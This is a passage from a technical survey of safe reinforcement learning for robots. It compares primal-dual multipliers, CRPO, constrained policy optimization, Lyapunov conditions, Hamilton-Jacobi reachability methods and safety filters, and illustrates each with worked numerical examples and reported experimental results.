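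Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute part of the problem to the falling multiplier. Once a policy becomes safe, the multiplier shrinks, and training for task reward can make the policy unsafe again. They add a second multiplier that never falls. When a safety critic, a learned estimate of an action's safety value, predicts that the agent's action is unsafe, the algorithm samples a few nearby actions to look for a safer one. It then trains the policy towards that action, weighted by the second multiplier. This extra training term drops to zero while the algorithm finds nothing to correct, but returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. In simulated tasks, the method reduced both violations and oscillation compared with ordinary and PID multipliers. It depends on the accuracy of the safety critic, and it doesn't guarantee safety during training because the agent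 still carries out its original action.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Lu and colleagues have a proof that the last policy, rather than a mixture, comes close to the best feasible one. They add a small bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. The robot's best response to a multiplier is then a smooth curve instead of a sudden switch:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0.1\lambda)/\tau}}$$

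With $\tau = 0.1$, the robot takes the short route 73 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 39$, 50 per cent at 40 and 27 per cent at 41. A multiplier of 40 leads to the correct mix with the bonus, whereas without it every mix is equally good at that multiplier.

They also shrink the multiplier $\lambda$ at each update, by a fraction proportional to a small constant $\mu$. This speeds up convergence but leaves a small error. The multiplier settles where the shortfall equals $\mu\lambda$, so with $\mu = 0.0001$ and $\lambda$ of about 40, the robot ends up 0.004 below its threshold.

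The number of policy updates needed for an error of order $\varepsilon$ depends on how many the agent makes between multiplier updates. With $K$ of them, and a good enough starting policy, it grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,2 + 3/2^K}}$$

The exponent is 3.5 for $K = 1$ and 2.375 for $K = 3$, and it approaches 2 as $K$ grows. According to Lu and colleagues, most earlier results of this kind required that episodes could start in any state, which is rarely true. Without that condition, the best earlier rate they list for a finite number of states was $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, for episodes of fixed length. Their main theorems assume exact value estimates, and the last policy may still miss the threshold by an amount of order $\varepsilon$.

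A designer can remove that remaining shortfall by training towards a stricter threshold. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a primal-dual algorithm for finite problems with a simulator. The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach a task value within $\varepsilon$ of the best with no violation, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the best earlier method. It averages occupancy measures rather than policies, so its output is a single policy. Like the guarantee by Lu and colleagues, its guarantee of no violation applies only to the final output and does not limit violations during training.

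### Switching between reward and safety

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) also avoids a slow multiplier, by not using a multiplier. Before each update, it estimates the current policy's safety value. If the estimate is at least $b$ minus a small tolerance, it updates the policy one step to increase task reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy one step to increase the safety value, ignoring task reward. If there are several constraints, it chooses any one that the policy violates and updates the policy to improve it.

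Suppose the robot starts on the short route, changes $q$ by 0.01 per step and has a tolerance of 0.005. It lowers $q$ for 45 steps until the safety value reaches 0.945, at $q = 0.55$. A step towards reward then raises $q$ to 0.56, which fails the test, and the next step brings it back. The policy stays within 0.01 of the boundary because it corrects a violation on the very next step, whereas a multiplier that has grown large can keep suppressing task reward long after the policy has become safe.

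After $T$ updates, the algorithm picks its output at random from the policies that passed the test. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of task value and the expected violation both shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The random choice matters less for safety than in primal-dual training because every candidate passed the test and so misses the threshold by at most the tolerance plus the estimation error.

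They prove a similar result for policies represented by a two-layer neural network and compare it with an earlier primal-dual analysis, in which violations shrink only as $1/T^{1/4}$. After 10,000 updates, ignoring constants, violations would be 0.01 under their result and 0.1 under the earlier one. The network adds an error that falls as $1/m^{1/8}$, where $m$ is its width, so halving this error requires a network 256 times as wide.

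The algorithm doesn't need a feasible starting policy, but it does nothing to keep the agent safe before the policy reaches the feasible region. The policy also regularly moves slightly outside that region, because the algorithm detects a violation only after it has occurred.

### Limiting how far each update can go

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to meet the threshold, at least approximately. This is difficult because the agent has to judge a new policy before trying it, using only data from the old one. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), relies on the fact that policies with similar action probabilities must have similar safety values.

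Let $A_g^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the safety advantage, the amount by which action $a$ in state $s$ improves on the old policy's average safety value there. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, Achiam and colleagues prove that

$$V_g^{\pi'}(\rho) - V_g^{\pi}(\rho) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_g^{\pi}(s,a)\right] - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon_g}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D(s)\right]$$

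Here $d^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of time that the old policy spends in each state. The distance $D(s)$ is half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in $s$, and $\epsilon_g$ is the size of the new policy's largest average safety advantage in any state.

The first term estimates the change in safety as if the new policy visited each state as often as the old one did, and the agent can calculate it from existing data. The second accounts for new actions leading to different states. If the first policy is feasible, updates that keep this lower bound above the threshold would never produce an infeasible one. But the second term grows so quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1 that the agent could take only tiny steps.

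CPO drops the second term and limits the size of the step instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\left[A_g^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \ge b$$

The new policy must also stay within a trust region, which means that its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. This divergence is another measure of distance between probability distributions. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a method built on CPO, points out that such an estimate of a policy's value has the correct value and slope at the current policy. The estimate becomes less accurate as the policy moves away.

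In exact form, this update guarantees that

$$V_g^{\pi_{k+1}}(\rho) \ \ge\ b - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_g}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The guarantee can be very weak. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon_g = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the allowed shortfall is about 140. If the safety signal lies between 0 and 1, safety values cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

Even the exact update is too expensive for a large network, and CPO replaces it with a simpler problem. Let $x$ be the change in the network's parameters, $u$ the gradient of the task objective and $w$ the gradient of the safety value. A matrix $H$ describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. The agent then solves

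$$\text{maximise } u^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho) + w^{\top}x \ge b, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

The solution has the form $x = \frac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}(u + \lambda w)$, where $\alpha$ is a multiplier for the step limit. As in primal-dual training, the step combines task reward with safety weighted by $\lambda$, but CPO recalculates $\lambda$ at every update, so the step never uses an outdated value.

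Sometimes no step within the trust region reaches the threshold. The agent then ignores the task and takes the largest allowed step towards safety:

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{w^{\top}H^{-1}w}}\;H^{-1}w$$

The algorithm needs this recovery step because the guarantee does not fully hold in practice. The linear problem is accurate only for small steps, and the agent estimates its gradients and safety value from a limited number of episodes. A final check shortens any step that appears to break the constraint, but it relies on the same estimates. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a margin by also penalising states from which a learned model predicted that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. In their experiments, this compensated for most of the error.

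CPO kept simulated robots close to the limit throughout training, while primal-dual training often over- or under-corrected. These results support approximate safety during training, but not the strict guarantee of the original bound. Achiam and colleagues also do not prove that CPO ends at the best feasible policy.

### A condition for each state

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) keeps policies feasible by turning the single requirement at the start of an episode into a condition that the agent can check in each state. The idea comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable by checking one step at a time.

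With costs converted to safety signals, their auxiliary function $\ell(s)$ is a floor under the safety value of each state. It is zero when the episode ends and at least $b$ at the starting state $s_0$. A policy is acceptable if, in every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[g(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\ell(s')\right] \ge \ell(s)$$

The current safety signal plus the expected floor at the next step must be at least the current floor. Applying this inequality at each later state until the episode ends shows that $V_g^{\pi}(s) \ge \ell(s)$ at every state. In particular, the safety value at the start is at least $b$.

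Constructing the floor requires a baseline policy that already meets the threshold, such as the safest policy available. The baseline's slack is the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. In the simplest version, dividing this slack by the baseline's expected number of steps gives an allowance for each step. The floor in a state is the baseline's safety value there minus the allowances for the remaining steps.

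Suppose the robot's baseline is the detour, which takes 10 steps, while the short route takes 5. The slack is 0.05, so the allowance is 0.005 per step. The floor is 0.95 at the fork. One step later it is $1 - 9 \times 0.005 = 0.955$ on the detour and $0.9 - 4 \times 0.005 = 0.88$ on the short route. The condition at the fork is then

$$0.88q + 0.955(1-q) \ge 0.95$$

The robot may therefore take the short route with probability at most 0.067. This new policy has a safety value of 0.993 and becomes the next baseline. Repeating the calculation raises $q$ to 0.12, then to about 0.38 after ten rounds, and gradually towards the best value of 0.5. Task reward is lower in the early rounds, but every policy along the way is feasible, whereas the primal-dual robot went through 800 infeasible ones.

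Chow and colleagues prove that this procedure, safe policy iteration, keeps every policy feasible and never lowers the task value from one policy to the next. They don't prove that it always reaches an optimal policy. The acceptable policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it, but checking this requires knowing roughly what the optimal policy is.

In tests on a 25-by-25 grid, an agent had to reach a goal quickly and hit no more than five obstacles on average. Five per cent of moves went in a random direction. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, safe policy iteration produced feasible policies with good returns at every obstacle density from 0 to 50 per cent. Lagrangian methods came close to the best return in most settings but began to violate the constraint as obstacles became denser. Simpler methods that imposed a fixed limit on each step stayed feasible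 but hardly improved on the baseline.

Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks that had to learn the task from experience, in some tests from images of the grid. These agents started from a random policy, which was not necessarily safe. Once they found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe, while agents trained with the Lagrangian method were more likely to violate the constraint. The proof does not cover this result, because a learned lower bound can be wrong and the network only approximates the policy that satisfies the condition. In *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, a follow-up on robots with continuous actions, Chow, Nachum and colleagues describe their aim more cautiously, as "near-safe" policies during training and at convergence.

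## The case for a bound that holds at every state

Under the average bound, the walking robot's best policy takes the short route on half of its walks and falls on one in ten of those. If a fall wrecks the robot, safe walks on other days do not make up for it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that an expected total spreads the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every time step, because it can keep a safe distance on average and still crash.

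Some safe reinforcement learning methods treat safety as a property of each state. The idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to determine which states a system can enter and which it can avoid.

### The safety value of a state

Reachability methods use the worst safety margin as the safety value, with a negative margin $g(s)$ for a failure. Leaving chance aside for now, a policy that starts in $s$ passes through a fixed sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ The safety value of a state is the best that any policy can achieve from there:

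$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t), \qquad V_g^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(s)$$

The safe set $\Omega$ contains every state where $V_g^{*}(s) \ge 0$. From each of them, at least one policy avoids failure forever.

A state can be acceptable now and still lie outside the safe set. Suppose a car that cannot steer is heading for a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The margin is its distance $d$ from the wall. At speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so its safety value is $d - v^2/10$. When $d$ is 30 metres, the safety value is 20 at 10 metres per second but −10 at 20 metres per second. At the higher speed, the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

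The threshold for a bound at every state is always zero, whereas Yu and colleagues complain that a limit on an expected total depends on engineering intuition and changes from task to task. Instead of choosing a limit, the designer has to design the margin function.

### A recursion with a minimum in place of a sum

An ordinary value function satisfies $V(s) = g(s) + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Later terms can make up for earlier ones because the equation adds them. The corresponding equation for the worst margin is

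$$V_g^{*}(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V_g^{*}(s')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst that remains after the best next action. Nothing later can raise the value above the present margin.

Control engineers solve the continuous-time version of this equation, called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, on a grid of states. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed approximating the solution with reinforcement learning.

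The equation as it stands does not suit learning because its update is not a contraction. A contraction shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting guess. Algorithms such as Q-learning, which start from a guess and update it repeatedly, rely on this property. For example, suppose a single state has a margin of 1 and always leads back to itself. Its true safety value is 1, but the equation becomes $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which every number up to 1 satisfies, so an agent that starts with a guess of −5 will never correct it.

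Fisac and colleagues restored the contraction by mixing in the present margin:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

For the looping state with $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial guess of −5 becomes −4.4, then −3.86, and approaches 1. One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, it ends at once and only the present margin counts. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* also uses discounting to obtain a contraction with a single solution.

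### The error that discounting introduces

A doomed state now gets a higher value because the episode may end before the failure. For example, suppose an agent moves through a chain of four states with margins 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.2. Its only action moves it to the next state, and it stays in the last one forever. Every state is therefore doomed, with a true safety value of −0.2.

| State | Margin | True safety value | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
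|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.085 | −0.169 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.017 | −0.181 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.130 | −0.193 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first state has a positive value, so the agent would treat it as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is correctly negative, but only because the chain is short. If all the earlier margins are 1, a state $n$ steps before the failure has the value $1 - 1.2\gamma^n$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this is positive when $n$ is at least 19. A controller that acts 50 times a second takes 19 steps in less than 0.4 seconds. For $\gamma = 0.999$ the value is positive when $n$ is at least 183.

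The discounted value approaches the true one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so implementations usually raise $\gamma$ during training. Raising $\gamma$ also weakens the contraction, so with $\gamma = 0.999$, a single update may remove only a thousandth of the remaining error.

The direction of the error depends on the task. *Safe Score Matching* and most of the other methods below only require the agent to avoid failure. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also requires the agent to reach a target, and proves that discounting then makes the computed set too small rather than too large. Discounting acts like a chance that the episode ends at each step, and an episode that ends before reaching the target counts as a failure.

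### Removing the error

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for inserting the discount ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, place it where it cannot change the sign. They multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time, and only then take the minimum. In its simplest discrete form, their rule for avoiding failure is

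$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

This is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. On the four-state chain with $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives the values −0.146, −0.162, −0.18 and −0.2, all correctly negative.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the idea on two small problems with known dynamics. In one, a point mass had to reach a target. In the other, a car with constant speed and a limited turning rate had to avoid a circular region. A small neural network learned the values, and for the car, the network's boundary between safe and unsafe states closely matched the one from a conventional grid solver. They have no proof that training with a neural network converges to the right solution, and the car has only three state variables.

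The exact rule also leaves little room for approximation errors. If an agent can stay safe forever, its discounted future margins approach zero, so every state in the safe set has a value of exactly zero. A state from which failure is unavoidable but far off has a value just below zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure of −0.2 that lies 50 steps ahead gives a value of about −0.001, so a network with a slightly larger error could classify that state as safe.

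The equation of Fisac and colleagues propagates information about a failure back only one step per update, so a robot that stumbles long before it falls is slow to learn that the stumble led to the fall. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by looking further ahead. The agent draws a random number of steps $n$, observes the margins over those steps, and uses the lowest as its training target. With probability $\delta^n$, the minimum also includes its current estimate for the state where it stopped. The average number of steps is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$.

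Separate settings now control stability and accuracy. The update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, and its solution approaches the true safety value as $\lambda$ approaches 1. With both set to 0.99, the first state of the four-state chain has a value of −0.199. Any $\lambda$ below 1 can still make a state look somewhat safer than it is, because some of the random windows end before the failure.

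They tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The robot's walking policy was already fixed, and the task was to predict whether it would lose its balance or be hit by a ball. The table gives two measures. Warning time is the share of the time before each failure during which the method had already predicted it. Missed states are the doomed states that the method labelled safe.

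| Task | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Warning time, one-step rule | Missed states, λ = 0.99 | Missed states, one-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

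Slow learning explains most of the gap in simulation. A version with $\lambda = 0$, which looks one step ahead but does not discount the margins, did almost as badly as the discounted rule. All the methods trained for only 2,000 steps, and more training might help the one-step rule.

The results on the real robot are much weaker. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the prediction missed a fifth of the doomed states in one task and nearly a third in the other. On flat ground, a horizon of about two steps gave slightly longer warnings than one of 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict, while a thrown ball follows a smooth path that motion-capture cameras can track.

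### One policy for the task and for safety

A value function that identifies the safe set does not determine how to do a task within it. An agent that always maximises its safety value would drive as far from every obstacle as it could. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent needs to take the safest action only at the boundary of the safe set, and is free to pursue the task inside it.

They train a single policy for both purposes. It solves

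$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[V_r^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s\in\Omega} + V_g^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf{1}_{s\notin\Omega}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g^{\pi}(s) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every starting state } s \in \Omega$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For starts inside the safe set, the agent maximises task value and must never fail. For the rest it cannot avoid failure, so it makes the worst margin as good as possible. The safety value here belongs to the current policy and satisfies $V_g^{\pi}(s) = \min\{g(s), V_g^{\pi}(s')\}$, which lets the agent learn it alongside the task value.

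This problem has a separate constraint for each state, so one multiplier is not enough. Yu and colleagues use a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ that varies with the state, and train the policy to maximise the average of $V_r^{\pi}(s) + \lambda(s)V_g^{\pi}(s)$. The multiplier rises wherever the policy's safety value is negative. Outside the safe set it would rise without limit, because no policy can make the safety value non-negative there. They cap it at a large number, so the safety term outweighs the task term in those states. Training therefore does not require the safe set to be known in advance.

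They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy when the dynamics are deterministic. If the starting states cover the whole safe set, a feasible policy keeps the agent safe from every state in it. Their agents also did better than earlier constrained learners in simulation, but later tests were less favorable. *Safe Score Matching* reran the algorithm on a simulated running robot, with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Two of the five training runs ended with the robot violating its speed limit at almost every step, which raised the average to 392 unsafe steps.

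Rao and colleagues dispense with the multiplier. Their unified operator combines the task value and the safety value in one recursion. Without chance or an adversary, it reads

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\ g(s)\} + \gamma\min\left\{r + \max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\ Q_g^{\pi}(s,a)\right\}$$

The safety value $Q_g^{\pi}$ caps the task value. An action that leads to failure has a negative cap, so no amount of task reward can make it attractive. The agent updates the safety value faster than the joint value, so that the cap keeps up with the changing policy.

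The cap must not bind on safe actions. If two safe actions have task values of 40 and 10 but both have a safety value of 0.1, the cap hides the difference between them. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin by a large number $K$, for which they prove that a sufficient size is

$$K^{*} = \frac{(2-\gamma)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta_{\Omega}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest task reward per step and $\delta_{\Omega}$ is the smallest safety value, over the safe set, that any of the safe policies has. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta_{\Omega} = 0.1$, the multiplier of the margin is 1,010. It grows without limit as $\delta_{\Omega}$ approaches zero, and such large numbers can make training unstable. In practice they set $K$ as high as training allows.

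They tested a neural version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated robot tasks, with an adversary that pushed the robot towards failure. Five trained agents per task each ran 300 evaluation episodes. The average cost per episode ranged from zero to 0.03 across the tasks. On one hopping task, JointSAC earned an average reward of 3,267, compared with 1,374 for the best competing method. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier earned more on a few tasks, such as a walking task (3,963 against 2,870), but had more violations on those tasks.

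The results are strong, although the formal guarantee does not hold with neural networks. The recursion also still uses the discounted safety value of Fisac and colleagues, so the unified operator makes the same error in the four-state chain unless $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### Acting outside the safe set

A robot may start outside the safe set, or a gust of wind may push it there. The method of Yu and colleagues then maximizes the worst margin along the path, which can lead the agent to stay unsafe when it could recover. Suppose one path has a margin of −0.5 at first and −0.4 at every later step, while another has a margin of −0.6 for one step and is safe from then on. The agent would choose the first path because its worst margin is better, even though that path never becomes safe.

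Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identified this flaw. They add that the worst margin is a weak training signal, because improving any other part of the path leaves it unchanged. Their method, RESPO, adds up the violations instead. Let $g^{-}(s)$ be the margin where it is negative and zero elsewhere, and let

$$W^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g^{-}(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0 = s\right]$$

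With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first path totals about −40 and the second −0.6, so the agent now accepts one worse moment and returns to safety. Ganai and colleagues prove this in general for deterministic dynamics. If some policy can return to the safe set in finite time and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy also returns, with the smallest possible discounted total of violations.

Inside the safe set, RESPO maximises task value subject to $W^{\pi}(s) = 0$. This bounds an expected total, but no term in the sum is positive, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one. A threshold of zero therefore expresses state-wise safety exactly. The drawback is that no policy can exceed this threshold, so Slater's condition fails and the proof of a zero duality gap for average bounds does not apply.

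*Safe Score Matching* keeps the objective of Yu and colleagues but changes the form of the policy. Most learned policies draw actions from a bell curve centred on a single action. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two safe actions is to fly straight into it. *Safe Score Matching* uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in five small steps and can therefore represent several separate groups of safe actions. Training pushes actions towards higher task value in states classified as safe using a learned safety value, and towards a smaller worst violation in all other states.

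On the running task where Yu and colleagues' algorithm often failed, the diffusion policy averaged 0.0 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 8.4 for RESPO. It also earned more reward (2,754 against 2,323) with a tenth of the training steps. On a swimming task, it averaged 0.5 unsafe steps, and the next lowest average was 6.5, but two other methods earned more reward within the budget.

The agent's safety depends on the learned safety value. If the error in that value never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the agent can stay safe by treating only states and actions with a learned value of at least $\varepsilon$ as safe. *Safe Score Matching* proves this but has no way to establish $\varepsilon$, and its experiments use a threshold of zero.

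### Values of zero and minus infinity

For some safety problems, it is enough to know whether an action is safe. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives each action a barrier value $B(s,a)$, which is 0 if the agent can stay safe with certainty after taking it and $-\infty$ if it cannot. Adding this to the task value leaves the values of safe actions unchanged and rules out all the others. The agent can learn the barrier without knowing anything about the task reward.

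After each step the agent receives a damage signal $d$, which is 1 for an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and makes the update

$$B_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \max_{a'}B(s',a') + \log(1-d) + B(s,a)$$

All values start at 0. Since $\log 1 = 0$ and $\log 0 = -\infty$, a single unsafe event permanently forbids an action. An action also becomes forbidden when it leads to a state where every action is forbidden. If entering the last state of the four-state chain causes damage, the agent rules out state 3 on its first run, state 2 on its second and state 1 on its third.

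Each of those runs ended in failure. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot avoid unsafe events during training, but they limit how many it needs. The agent finds all unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. In the simplest case, where it repeatedly chooses among options that each cause damage with a fixed probability $\mu$, it uses an unsafe option at most $1/\mu$ times on average before discarding it. The walking robot would give up the short route after about ten walks, or about 1,000 if the risk of a fall were one in 1,000.

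### Chance, caution and the choice of margin

The walking robot also shows a drawback of this approach. The short route can end in a fall, so a rule that allows no failure forbids it. The robot always takes the detour and earns 6 instead of 8. It would do the same even if the chance of a fall on the short route were one in a million. If the detour had a tiny risk as well, no policy would be safe and the safe set would be empty.

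Ganai and colleagues consider the strict definition impractical for this reason, since in many random environments even the safest policy has some chance of failure almost everywhere. RESPO therefore estimates the probability $\phi^{\pi}(s)$ that a policy will ever enter an unsafe state:

$$\phi^{\pi}(s) = \max\left\{\mathbf{1}_{s \text{ is unsafe}},\ \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{\pi}(s')\right]\right\}$$

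The method uses this probability for the safest policy in place of a yes-or-no safe set. A state from which the safest policy fails 30 per cent of the time counts as 70 per cent inside the set. This makes the method usable when outcomes are random, but it brings back a trade-off between task reward and risk in the states where the two conflict. In a different relaxation, proposed by Castellano and colleagues in 2021, the designer tolerates a small rate of damage and the agent uses a statistical test to discard options that exceed it, though the test may also discard some acceptable ones.

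Rao and colleagues keep a strict guarantee by planning against an adversary, but their recursion also averages over any remaining randomness in the next state. Suppose the short route leads to a state with a safety value of 1 with probability 0.9, and to a state with a value of −0.5 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.85, so the route would count as safe. They exclude such cases in their proof by assuming that any action with some chance of leaving the safe set has a clearly negative value. Where that assumption fails, good outcomes can again offset bad ones, which the state-wise bound was meant to prevent.

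The way a designer describes the safe set can also make a method more cautious. Many engineers use a control barrier function, a hand-built formula whose value must stay non-negative. Yu and colleagues note that such formulas often cover only part of the true safe set and so rule out good policies. Reachability methods are less cautious in this respect because they are designed to find the largest safe set.

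All the methods based on the worst margin need a margin function, whereas barrier values need only the damage signal. A distance to a wall is easy to measure, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that continuous margins are often hard to specify in unstructured surroundings, and that their agent must observe the full state. A designer could use a margin of 1 for acceptable states and −1 for failures, but the agent would then get no warning before a failure.

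Even when a margin is available, the true safe set depends only on its sign, but the solution to the discounted equation also depends on its size. If the last state in the four-state chain had a margin of −2 instead of −0.2, the first state's value at $\gamma = 0.9$ would be −1.23 instead of 0.085. Failure is unavoidable from the first state in both cases, but the harsher score would change its classification from safe to unsafe.

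## The case for checking actions outside the learner

The methods described so far train one policy both to do the task and to satisfy a safety requirement. Many control engineers distrust this arrangement because the policy keeps changing as it learns from reward, and an error anywhere in a large network can produce a dangerous action. They would let the learner maximize reward and put a safety filter between it and the motors. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes such a filter as intervening only to prevent a failure.

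A filter also gives engineers less to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out that engineers can check the backup policy, which takes over in an emergency, instead of the learned policy. The backup may be as simple as a linear controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that one filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

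### A threshold on each action

The simplest filters compare the safety value of each proposed action with a threshold:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_g(s, a_{\text{task}}) \ge b \\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.95, this rule bars the walking robot from the short route, which has a safety value of 0.90. The robot always takes the detour and earns 6, while the randomised policy that the average bound allows earns 8. If the threshold were lowered to 0.90, the robot could take the short route every time, earning 10 and falling on one walk in ten. The rule checks each action separately, so it cannot limit the short route to half of the walks, as the randomised policy does.

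The same rule can be too lenient when small risks add up. Suppose a walk has ten forks, each with a safe path and a shortcut that carries a 5 per cent risk of a fall. If $Q_g$ is the probability of staying upright when the robot acts as safely as possible after the current step, every shortcut scores 0.95 and passes. But a robot that takes all ten shortcuts has about a 0.60 probability of staying upright. A safety critic can avoid this by estimating the safety of the robot's actual policy, including later shortcuts, but its target then changes whenever the policy does.

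### Learning when to turn back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) treats an action as safe if the agent can undo it. The agent learns a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting conditions. A running robot, for example, earns reset reward for standing upright near its starting point. Before each forward action, the agent checks the action's value under the reset policy, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If this value is below a cutoff $Q_{\min}$, the agent skips the action and the reset policy takes control. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is the probability that the reset will succeed.

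Both policies learn from the agent's own experience, so the critic is unreliable in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble, usually of 20 networks with different random starting weights. In most experiments, the agent turns back if any network gives a value below the cutoff. A person has to reset the robot only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

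In simulation, an arm that pushed a puck reached the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A robot running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck where it could learn nothing. With only one network in the ensemble, the arm failed to learn and still needed many resets.

The right amount of caution depended on the task. In a small grid world, raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening training. At higher cutoffs, agents that relied on the ensemble's lowest or average estimate never solved the task. Only agents that turned back when every estimate was low explored efficiently. In the robot tasks, the choice among these ways of using the ensemble made little difference.

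In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) give the agent recorded examples of failure before it starts the task, so that it fails less often itself. For navigation, they place the agent at various positions and steer it into the nearest obstacle. For lifting a block from a group, they guide the gripper towards the block and add random noise so that blocks are likely to topple. They supplied 20,000 recorded steps for the lifting task, though 1,000 were enough for good performance.

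Their critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a safety value that satisfies

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-c)\left(1 - \gamma + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_g(s',a')\right]\right)$$

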